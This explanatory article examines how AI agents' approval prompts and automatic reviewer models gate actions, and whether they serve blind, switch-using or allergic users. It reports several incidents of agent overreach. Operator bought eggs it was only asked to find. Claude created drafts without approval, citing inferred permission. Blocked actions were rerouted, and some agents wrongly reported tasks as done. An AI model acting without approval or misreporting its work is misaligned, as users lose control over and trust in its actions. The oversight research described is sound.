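# Whether AI agents' approval gates misjudge risk for users with disabilities and other atypical needs

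## How an approval gate decides when to ask

An AI agent is a software system that takes in information about its surroundings, reasons about it with some independence, and acts toward a user's goal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 695 documented incidents, uses roughly this definition. People give agents tasks such as answering email, booking travel and shopping. Most agents ask for approval before some actions and take others without asking, and the rule for when to ask is usually the same for every user. But users differ in how badly a mistake would hurt them, how likely they are to spot it, and how much effort it takes them to answer a question. A rule that suits the average user may therefore stop the agent at the wrong moments for some disabled people and others with unusual health or circumstances.

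An approval gate is a point where an AI agent must get a go-ahead before it acts. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to repeat last week's grocery order. The agent adds the items to the basket, accepts the store's suggested replacement for the usual granola, which is out of stock, books a delivery slot and pays. The product could place a gate before the agent accepts the replacement, before it books the slot, or only before it pays, when the new granola is line 19 of a 30-line basket. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined.

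A gate holds the agent back only when the estimated risk of an action is above a set threshold. Without a working gate, an agent can buy something the user only asked it to look for. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an incident in which a journalist asked Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

### What the gate looks at

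An approval gate usually considers the type of action first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the gate as a sequence in which some rules block dangerous actions, others let low-risk actions run, and whatever remains goes to the user. The rules sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) grouped actions under four plain headings for people outside the software industry: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Commercial products keep similar lists. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asks before it finalizes actions that "affect the state of the world", while Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions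 guide* rules out purchases for every user.

*From Interaction to Impact* (2024) presents a finer scheme, developed through workshops with 12 specialists in AI, AI safety and user interfaces. It sorts the effects of a phone action into ten broad categories, including effects on the user's assets, effects on other people, reversibility, and whether the user can verify that the action worked.

The replacement granola looks harmless on nearly all of these counts. It costs a few dollars, nobody outside the household sees it, and the shopper can cancel until the order leaves the store. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) similarly says that a wrong pair of shoes "could inconvenience and frustrate the user". These judgments are based on the action, without regard to who will eat the granola.

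### When asking pays

This reference uses a simple model of its own to bring the person in. Suppose an agent is about to act, and let

- p be the chance that the action is wrong for this user
- L be the loss to this user if the wrong action goes ahead
- q be the chance that this user would catch the error from the prompt
- c be the cost to this user of answering, in time, effort or pain, put into dollars like L.

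If the agent does not ask, the user's expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability of an error and L is the loss it would cause. If the agent asks, the user catches an error with probability q, which reduces the expected loss to p × (1 − q) × L. Asking also places a burden c on the user, whether or not there is an error to catch. Asking is therefore worthwhile when the reduction in expected loss, p × q × L, exceeds c.

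*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this reasoning to work from the 1950s and 1960s on the value of information, meaning what it is worth to learn something before deciding. Current research on agents uses its own versions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) scores an agent by its task reward minus a weighted burden on the user's attention, where the weight is the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of that burden. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can keep searching for an answer or incur a fee by asking a person. In the paper's numerical example, the agent asks at once when the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search when it is 3, after three when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. The mathematics allows both the fee and the loss to differ between users.

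The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Case | p | q | L | c | p × q × L | Ask? | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement granola, typical shopper | 0.02 | 0.8 | $5 | $0.10 | $0.08 | No | $0.10 |
| Same, shopper with a severe allergy | 0.02 | 0.8 | $2,000 | $0.10 | $32 | Yes | $8 |
| Same allergy, prompt omits the ingredients | 0.02 | 0.05 | $2,000 | $0.10 | $2 | Yes | $38 |
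| Another action, prompt easy to answer | 0.1 | 0.8 | $5 | $0.10 | $0.40 | Yes | $0.10 |
| Same action, prompt hard to answer | 0.1 | 0.8 | $5 | $1.50 | $0.40 | No | $0.50 |

For the typical shopper, a prompt about the granola would save eight cents and cost ten, so the gate should allow the purchase without asking. Only L changes for the shopper with the allergy, but that makes the same prompt worth $32.

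The allergy case goes wrong if the prompt gives the brand and price but not the ingredients. Asking still cuts the expected loss by $2 and costs ten cents, so the gate still asks and seems to work. But the expected loss after asking is now $38, compared with $8 when the prompt includes the ingredients and $40 with no gate.

In the last two rows, the action could be choosing a delivery slot. A prompt worth forty cents is justified if answering it takes ten cents' worth of effort, but not if it takes $1.50 worth. The effort might be that high for someone who works a computer with a single switch and has to step through the options on the screen.

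The rule can also be written as p × L > c ÷ q, with the gate's risk estimate on the left and the threshold on the right. If answering costs the user ten cents and they catch four errors in five, the threshold is 12.5 cents. If answering costs $1.50, it is about $1.88. The threshold rises as q falls, and at q = 0 the gate never asks, although the granola is as dangerous as before. A prompt that the user cannot check gives no protection, so the choice is then between repairing the prompt and rejecting the replacement.

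### What studies of agents suggest for p, q and c

Error rates have been falling. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that Operator, run without its safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong item in a food delivery, and a medication reminder with the wrong date. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its new model was significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorized transactions or lose data. Neither result measures p exactly, because a replacement item that any tester would accept can still be wrong for a person with an allergy. That person's p may not fall as fast as the average.

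The best direct evidence on q comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 80 volunteers, divided among four prompt designs, each reviewed 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next step, and 24% with a prompt that repeated the user's original instruction and spelled out the consequence. That raised q from about 0.45 to about 0.76. The more detailed prompt also increased the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and reduced approvals of harmless requests from 92% to 86%, a drop that the model above leaves out. These values are rough, since only 20 people tested each design.

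Yan had 34 people approve or deny 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. They approved 40% of those seven, including reading bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants may have been happy with the lounge pass, so 0.6, the share they denied, is probably a low estimate of q. The 18 prompts took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds each. At $20 an hour, eight seconds is worth about 4 cents and 33 seconds about 18 cents, so the ten cents in the table is a fair guess for people like these. The $1.50 would correspond to four and a half minutes, or to less time but more strain.

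People are also poor judges of their own q. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when nothing failed on the screen they often missed the defect and were still highly confident. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by reading the screen and clicking or typing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), another set of studies, found that people who reviewed such an agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large effects, such as a changed ingredient. None of these studies was about disabled users, and their values for q and c may not carry over to someone who hears the prompt one element at a time or needs several minutes to reply.

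### Three ways to fail

A *missed stop* occurs when a gate lets through an action that this user would have wanted held. Any gate that sets L at $5 makes this error for the shopper with the allergy. A *needless stop* is an interruption for an action that was not worth this user's effort to review, like the delivery-slot question at $1.50. An *uninformed approval* occurs when the gate asks and the user agrees but had no way to check the action, as when the ingredients are missing.

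These three errors need different repairs. To fix missed stops, the gate needs a higher estimate of L for this person or a lower threshold. Needless stops call for fewer prompts, or for prompts that take less effort to answer. Uninformed approvals require a change to the prompt's content or format; changing the threshold won't help, because the gate already asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show how recoverable an action is.

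Lowering the threshold for everyone would reduce missed stops but increase needless ones. A gate that assumes L is $5 calculates a ten-cent risk for every replaced item. Without information about a shopper's allergy, it could protect that shopper only by setting its threshold below ten cents, and it would then stop for everyone's replacements. Each prompt would leave a typical shopper only two cents worse off. A shopper without the allergy whose answers cost $1.50 would be $1.42 worse off each time, or $14.20 for a basket with ten replacements. The same person may also have the allergy and use a switch, and want a prompt about granola but not about dish soap. If the gate assigns both products the same average risk, no single threshold can produce a prompt for one and not the other.

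Extra prompts also wear down the attention that q depends on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Needless prompts may therefore lead a user to turn the gate off, leaving it unable to stop actions it should catch. Fatigue can also mislead a gate that learns from past answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than preference.

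### Undoing depends on the person

Gates rely heavily on reversibility, which they generally treat as a property of the action. *From Interaction to Impact* describes five grades of reversibility. A user can undo some actions in one step and others in several. Some can be undone only before a deadline, such as a message that the sender can retract for two minutes. Others depend on the stage of the process, as when a shopper can cancel an order before it ships but must return it afterwards. The last grade covers actions that take outside help to undo, for instance from customer service. Each grade assumes that the user notices the mistake in time and can work the controls. A person who types slowly may not find the right menu within two minutes.

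A cancelled ride is a nuisance to someone who can book another or walk. But if it was the only wheelchair-accessible van that evening, or was taking a patient to dialysis, rebooking may come too late. An overheated room can harm a person whose spinal cord injury impairs temperature control, particularly if an agent changed the thermostat overnight and the person cannot reach the dial. One tap restores the setting but does not undo the hours in the heat. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that undoing is possible only if what it requires "still exists and is within reach". What is within reach varies from person to person. An action is therefore irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would place a burden on the affected person that they cannot easily bear. By that definition, buying the $31 eggs is reversible for most people but may be irreversible for someone with $40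 left until payday.

People have atypical needs when disability, health or circumstances give them needs that differ from what the default settings assume. Examples include blind people who use a screen reader (software that speaks an interface aloud or sends it to a braille display) and people with tremor, memory loss or a severe allergy. Atypical needs can also be temporary, as for someone with a broken wrist for six weeks or a parent holding a baby in one arm for ten minutes. *From Interaction to Impact* used a situational case in its workshops, where participants imagined a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy. The parent can usually put off an approval question until the baby is asleep, but a person with a lasting impairment cannot wait for the impairment to pass.

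A disability does not make every action unusual. A deaf shopper who reads the granola prompt on a screen may have the same p, q, L and c as anyone else. But if the agent then fills in the delivery form and picks "call me" as the driver's contact method, p for that step is close to one.

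## Claude and ChatGPT: permission defaults built for the average user

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes product-level policies, which apply the same permission rules to everyone who uses an agent, from user-level policies, which can differ from person to person. Its example is a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. That rule obstructs a traveler who books through a small specialist agency, and it is too loose for a traveler who never wants the details sent at all. Commercial agents mix the two kinds of policy. The company decides which actions count as risky and sets the defaults, and users can adjust some of these choices.

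### How permissions work in late 2026

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for work other than programming. It reaches services such as email through connectors, each of which contains separate tools for actions such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, whether Claude asks before using a tool depends on the mode set for the conversation and the permission set for that tool.

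| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, but destructive tools still get a check or a prompt | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless the automatic reviewer flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

In auto mode, an automatic reviewer, which is a model, approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. This mode is becoming the default on paid plans for individuals and teams, so a tool marked "Needs approval" will usually run without the user's approval. People who want to see every email before it is sent have to find the sending tool and choose "Always ask", a setting that Anthropic is still rolling out.

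Anthropic describes the order of decisions in most detail for Claude Code, its programming agent. In auto mode, the software first checks each action Claude proposes against rules that allow it, block it or require a prompt. If no rule matches, Claude can generally read files and edit those in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which by default blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and destroying files that existed before the session. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another route, usually without the user being asked. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software resumes prompting the user. Users cannot change these limits.

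The reviewer follows written instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the parts on how to interpret an action are "the same for everyone", while users can rewrite the parts on which places to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. The default rules concern code, passwords and servers. Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as telling Claude to wait for their review before publishing anything, and the reviewer will treat that as a reason to block. But the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, so a lasting limit needs a written rule.

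Anthropic varies the default by type of customer. Cowork starts in Manual mode on Enterprise plans, and so does Claude Code in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But an individual whose health makes an agent's mistakes dangerous gets the ordinary default and has to change it.

ChatGPT handles connected apps and websites separately. For an app such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four settings: ask every time, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow everything. Users can choose a different setting for each connected account if the app supports it, but OpenAI decides which actions are low-risk. OpenAI says that actions such as sending a message, making a purchase or sharing health information may need more review.

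ChatGPT visits websites through a browser on a remote computer. By default, it asks the user before opening a new site, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The user can hand that decision to a reviewer, allow every site, or allow and block sites individually. Permission to open a site doesn't cover bookings or payments made there, which OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask about separately in the chat.

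Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, also asks the user for approval by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommends this setting for most tasks. It lets Codex edit files in its workspace, but Codex stops to ask before using the internet or going outside that workspace. In the desktop app, users must enable the automatic reviewer before it appears in the menu. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, they can also replace the reviewer's policy with their own text. This is a full user-level policy, though setting it requires editing a configuration file, and OpenAI advises copying the whole default policy first.

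Google's Gemini can act for users in the Chrome browser. In April 2026, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* listed payments, terms of service and new accounts among the steps that Gemini may hand back to the user. Gemini was also meant to ask before it sent messages, submitted forms, or opened sites with highly sensitive health or financial data. A person with a chronic illness who has an agent check a patient portal every week would see the health prompt far more often than a healthy user, even if both found it equally unnecessary. By August, Google let users turn auto browse off and told them that they were responsible for Gemini's actions. In November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Google's Tasks in Gemini was now free in six countries.

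### Five agents in May and June 2026

Michael and Roesner, security researchers at the University of Washington, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and Codex. They used accounts created for the tests and, where users could grant an agent permissions, gave it access to a test mailbox or a folder. They assigned small tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, repeated them under each setting, and tried to withdraw the access.

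Michael and Roesner found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. A user complained about the same problem on OpenAI's forum, in *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*. ChatGPT asked for confirmation each time it updated an entry in the user's project plan, and the user always approved. The stops were needless, and the user proposed a revocable permission to cover the repeated edits.

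Agent mode, by contrast, worked in a remote browser for which users could not set any permissions. The agent opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so in chat mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes built-in confirmations for high-impact actions, but Michael and Roesner found no setting that let users add more.

Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the step as needing no approval. When they asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on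 July 2. An unwanted draft is easy to delete, but users who relied on the setting would have wrongly believed that Claude would always ask before creating one.

The researchers also couldn't withdraw Cowork's access to a folder from an old session. Codex's reviewer was off by default, and once a user turned it on, it covered every tool in the session.

The companies have since changed several of these controls. OpenAI has retired agent mode, its cloud browser has settings for websites, and some ChatGPT users can now approve app actions in advance. Anthropic's "Always ask" setting fills the gap in the chatbot for those who have it, though Anthropic warns that some features do not fully support it yet. The walkthrough therefore describes the controls as they were in early summer 2026. It had no disabled participants, so it shows which controls existed but not how much work they would take to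 use with a screen reader or a switch.

### Anthropic's case for the new default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans from August 14, 2026, and began extending it to most Claude apps in late October. It did so because people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they apparently did object when they had something substantial to judge.

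The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives from Codex. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written standing permissions for commands, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything.

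Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. They worked in a test environment and approved or denied prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and no dangerous command ever ran.

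The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so a human check on top of the reviewer would have added very little. Testers stopped the command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. In the model from the previous section, that drop raises the expected loss needed to justify a ten-cent prompt from about 59 cents to $2.

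These catch rates are far below those in the small studies described earlier, whose participants saw only 12 or 18 requests, more than a third of them bad. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a run of ordinary ones, which is closer to daily use. But they were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. People may check more carefully when their own work is at risk.

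Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use because they cover only flagged sessions. Anthropic also didn't assign users to modes at random, so those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work or using Claude differently in other ways.

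The reviewer did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that staff examined, it identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. It might, for example, treat a request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed each action with care.

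Anthropic employees wrote both accounts, and the company commissioned the tester study and sells the product. I still expect the main result to hold if someone else repeats the work, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large.

### Whether the evidence covers atypical users

Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". It gives no separate figures for disabled people or users of assistive technology, although Claude Code has a screen reader mode. A breakdown might not have been conclusive. If one tester in 20 had a disability that affected how they read prompts, that would be about 53 people, and at the average rate seven of them would have stopped the command. With so few people, the group's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 25%. But even a group that stopped these commands at three times the average rate would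 have caught far fewer than the reviewer did.

There is much less evidence about harms that depend on who the user is. On Anthropic's severity scale, ten means irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Seven covers damage like deleting rows from a live database, and zero is a fully reversible change on the user's own machine. Cancelling the only wheelchair-accessible van available that evening has no obvious place on this scale, and a grader who saw only a cancelled booking might score it near the bottom. Anthropic also says its data are specifically about Claude Code, but the apps that received the new default in October handle email, calendars and web pages.

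A reviewer may also lack the facts that make an action dangerous for one user. When Claude Code sends an action for review, it includes the user's messages and most of Claude's earlier actions but removes the contents of files and web pages, so that hostile text in them cannot sway the decision. In Cowork, the reviewer can see the latest screenshot when Claude uses a browser. But if Claude orders groceries through a connector, the ingredients of the replacement granola might appear only in the store's reply. A reviewer that never receives that reply might see little more than a product number, even if the shopper had mentioned the allergy.

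The model from the previous section shows when this matters. Let r be the chance that the reviewer blocks an action that is wrong for this user. Handing the decision to the reviewer saves the user the effort c and changes the expected loss from p × (1 − q) × L to p × (1 − r) × L. If we ignore wrongly blocked actions, the user should keep the prompt only if p × (q − r) × L exceeds c. In the tester study, q was 0.136 and r was 0.89, so the reviewer was the better choice whatever the values of L and c.

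For the shopper with the allergy, suppose the prompt lists the ingredients and q is 0.8, while the reviewer has little to go on and r is 0.05. With the earlier values of p and L, the prompt is worth $30 more than the reviewer, so the shopper should keep it even if answering costs $1.50. For the typical shopper, the prompt is worth 7.5 cents more than the reviewer but costs ten cents to answer, so the reviewer should decide. All of these values except the two from the tester study are invented, and none of the studies above measured r for personal harms.

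There is a strong case that automatic review most helps the people who find prompts hardest to answer. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, for which manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The automatic reviewer approved 713 requests and denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those seven cases, which left three questions for the user. At the eight seconds per prompt that Yan measured, answering 720 prompts takes 96 minutes. Someone who needs a minute to reach and press the right button would spend 12 hours on them, but only three minutes on the three remaining questions. The proportions would differ for shopping or email, but any large cut in prompts saves more time for a person who answers slowly.

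Such a person may also be safer. If each answer takes more effort, they may stop paying attention well before the fiftieth prompt, although none of these studies tested that. Some people would turn the gate off, and a reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions is much safer than no gate. Even a mediocre reviewer would do better than a prompt that the user cannot check.

Anthropic advises people to stay close and review what Claude does, or consider going back to Manual mode, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. That is reasonable for someone who has few such tasks and answers quickly. Auto mode with "Always ask" on selected tools is a better fit for a switch user with a severe allergy. This works well for email, where sending a message can be a separate tool. But if a grocery service has a single tool for changing the basket, that user must still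 choose between a prompt for every item and no prompt for the granola.

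## Blind users: hearing, checking and answering an agent's prompt

An approval prompt protects people only if they can notice that the agent is waiting, check what it is about to do, and give the answer they intend. Sighted people often do all of this in a few seconds, but a screen reader user gets the prompt one element at a time and can have trouble with any of these steps.

If the user doesn't notice the prompt, the agent usually just waits and the task stalls. If the user can't check it, the approval is uninformed. If answering is awkward, c goes up, and a user who can't tell which option is selected may approve something by accident.

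Noticing an agent's prompt is hard partly because a screen reader follows one place on the screen while the agent may be working in another. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 screen reader users for two weeks as they programmed with GitHub Copilot, whose agent mode edits files and runs commands by itself. The participants liked handing over work, but they had to move between several views and found it hard to keep track of what the assistant was doing and what came next.

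Adding sounds does not necessarily help. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) covers 40 blind and low-vision software professionals. Some complained that Copilot beeped at every suggestion and then interrupted their screen reader to read it out. They turned features off or learned to ignore much of the noise. Nobody had to answer these code suggestions, but a person who has learned to ignore an assistant's beeps may also miss the one that announces a prompt.

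### Claude Code before and after its screen reader mode

Claude Code's original version runs in a terminal, a window that shows only text, but it suited screen readers poorly because it used the text to draw boxes, animations and its own cursor. Screen readers and braille displays follow the terminal's real cursor, which stayed at the bottom of the screen while the user typed elsewhere.

On March 20, 2026, Hinderer (2026) raised the problem in *Claude Code not using the native terminal's cursor*, a post to a mailing list for braille display software, and listed earlier reports of it on GitHub, where Anthropic collects them. Three days later, Hinderer posted *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue* (2026) on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products. Three of the earlier reports had been closed and locked, so Hinderer asked readers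 to comment in large numbers on a new one.

This worked within days, but only in part. On March 27, Hinderer wrote that version 2.1.84 put the cursor in the right place when people typed a request. In menus, it still sat at the bottom of the screen instead of on the selected item. Permission prompts were menus of this kind, so users still couldn't follow the cursor when deciding whether to let Claude act.

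Others in the AppleVis thread described how they coped. One signed in to Codex without knowing which option they were choosing, and happened to pick the right one. That user now gets few prompts and usually presses Enter to accept the default. If the default is to approve, the gate gives them little protection. Another gave up on Claude Code in the terminal and moved to the desktop app, which worked well. These posts show that the same agent can be usable in one interface and not in another, though they are too few to show how common such problems were.

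In its release notes for July 13–17, 2026, Anthropic announced a screen reader mode for the terminal. The mode prints plain text in reading order, without boxes or animations, and labels each message so users can tell Claude's replies from their own requests. The table draws on Anthropic's guide to the mode and on its help article, *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader*.

| Requirement | What the mode does | What can still go wrong |
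|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Rings the terminal's bell when a permission prompt appears, and labels the prompt "Permission Required:" | Some terminals keep the bell off by default, and the same bell marks a finished reply or a finished long-running tool |
| Checking | Prints a proposed file edit as plain text, with added and removed lines marked, and keeps earlier output for rereading | New output can pull the screen reader away from what the user is reading |
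| Answering | Numbers the options in a menu, and takes a typed y or n for yes-or-no questions | The user has to turn the mode on, because it does not detect a running screen reader |

Typed answers should solve much of the menu problem, since the user no longer has to find out which line is selected. The mode helps less with checking. It lets people hear a proposed edit before they approve it, but Anthropic describes it as a change to the terminal interface only. If a prompt gives a command without explaining its effect on the user's files, the mode doesn't add that explanation. Anthropic's guide doesn't report whether users of the mode catch more bad actions.

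Auto mode became the default a month later, so many of these newly readable prompts now appear only if the user asks for them. This makes the quality of the remaining prompts more important.

### How blind people check their own work

The best measurements of checking come from people using a computer without an agent. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (February 2026), Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people each doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows, such as adding a frying pan to a shopping cart, making a chart in Excel, and moving material between programs. Sighted participants averaged 92 seconds per task and completed 99% of the tasks. Blind and low-vision participants averaged 211 seconds, completed about 85%, and pressed about 180 keys per task, mostly to move around the screen.

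The recordings showed a habit that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues call "verify-before-commit". Blind and low-vision participants waited for the screen reader to finish speaking, checked that they were in the right window, and often repeated an action to confirm it had worked. They also listened for confirmations such as "Saved" or "Added to cart". Sighted participants rarely repeated an action, because they could see the result. The habit slowed people down but led to fewer premature or incorrect actions.

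This habit does not transfer easily to an agent. A user can set a font again and listen to what the screen reader announces, but can't send an email again to find out whether the first one was right. When an agent does the work, the user also misses the small confirmations they would have received along the way, and the approval prompt may be the only place left to check.

Checking an AI's work takes time as well. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people who followed an AI's written instructions described carrying out each step, listening to the result, and going back to check that nothing else had changed. Tasks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes.

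Blind and low-vision participants took 2.3 times as long as sighted ones, which allows a rough estimate of what a prompt costs. If the same slowdown applies to prompts, the 16 and 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for short and detailed prompts become about 37 and 75. At $20 an hour, the extra detail costs a blind user about 22 cents and a sighted user 9 cents. The detail raised q by 0.31, so it is worth its cost when p × L is above about 70 cents for the blind user and 30 cents for the sighted user. The estimate is uncertain because the slowdown was measured on whole tasks and the gain in q comes from a study that was not about disabled people. If it is roughly right, a screen reader user needs the full detail for a bank transfer but would be better off with a short prompt, and more detail on request, for a delivery slot.

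Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also had agents do the 60 tasks alone. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% with a mouse, a keyboard and a normal view of the screen. It completed 41.7% with only a keyboard, which is how most screen reader users work, and 28.3% with the screen magnified to 150%. Qwen3-VL, an open model, completed 20% in the normal condition and none in the other two. Claude's keyboard-only figure is more reliable than its magnifier figure, because the paper's breakdown by type of task doesn't add up to the magnifier figure but does add up to the keyboard-only one.

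The keyboard-only agent was a poor imitation of a blind user because it worked from pictures of the full screen and could not use the speech from the screen reader running in the background. The test also had no approval prompts and nobody supervising, so it is only indirectly relevant to gates. It found that an agent does best when it points and clicks in ways that a screen reader user can't easily follow, and that making it work by keyboard cut its success rate nearly in half. Agents in all three conditions also tended to do every step except the last, such as choosing PDF as the format but never pressing "Save". A person who listens for "Saved" would notice the missing step, but someone who relies on the agent's report that it has finished might not.

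### Three weeks with an agent

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest look so far at blind people using a computer-use agent in daily life. Eight blind screen reader users, aged 24 to 68, installed a prototype called OLLA on their own Windows computers. They started it with a keyboard shortcut and gave it instructions in ordinary language. At each step, OLLA sent a model a screenshot and a structured list of the controls on the screen, carried out the action the model chose, and then gave audio feedback, so users heard about each action after it had happened.

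Over three weeks, the participants gave OLLA 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, mostly Microsoft Office. OLLA, running on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them. Kodandaram and colleagues later ran the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5%. Newer models have replaced those tested here and in the A11y-CUA study, so current agents probably succeed much more often.

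GPT-5 did part of the job and then went wrong in 34% of cases. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, the agent sometimes changed only the font. In one Excel task, it failed to recognize that it had finished and kept adding new sheets. In another case, it wrongly reported that Word had no setting for custom margins. A sighted user can see the wrong font size or the extra sheets at a glance, but a blind user has to search for them. The agent's own report is the easiest thing to check, but it may be wrong.

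Some participants kept OLLA away from banking, passwords and personal documents, so the commands provide little evidence about the actions where a missed stop would do the most damage. Two likely reasons are that they distrusted the agent and that they knew OLLA recorded screenshots for the researchers. People who avoid using an agent for banking have to do it themselves, at the slower pace that the A11y-CUA recordings show, and records of agents' mistakes don't include this extra time.

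In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted the agent to explain its plans and confirm its assumptions before it did anything hard to undo, such as changing settings, modifying or deleting files, or handling sensitive information. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one 68-year-old woman said. Some also wanted less automation, with the agent telling them where they were, what the options were and what to do next. Researchers have built an agent called Morae that pauses when the user has a choice to make.

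Most of the actions on the participants' list already trigger prompts in commercial agents, so the interviews give little reason to think that blind users need a very different list. However, participants also wanted to stay involved when a result would be hard to verify, and how hard it is to verify depends on the person. For example, moving a picture on a slide is low-stakes and reversible. A sighted user can see whether the picture now covers the title, but a blind user may learn of the mistake from the audience. A gate based only on stakes and reversibility would allow the move without asking either user.

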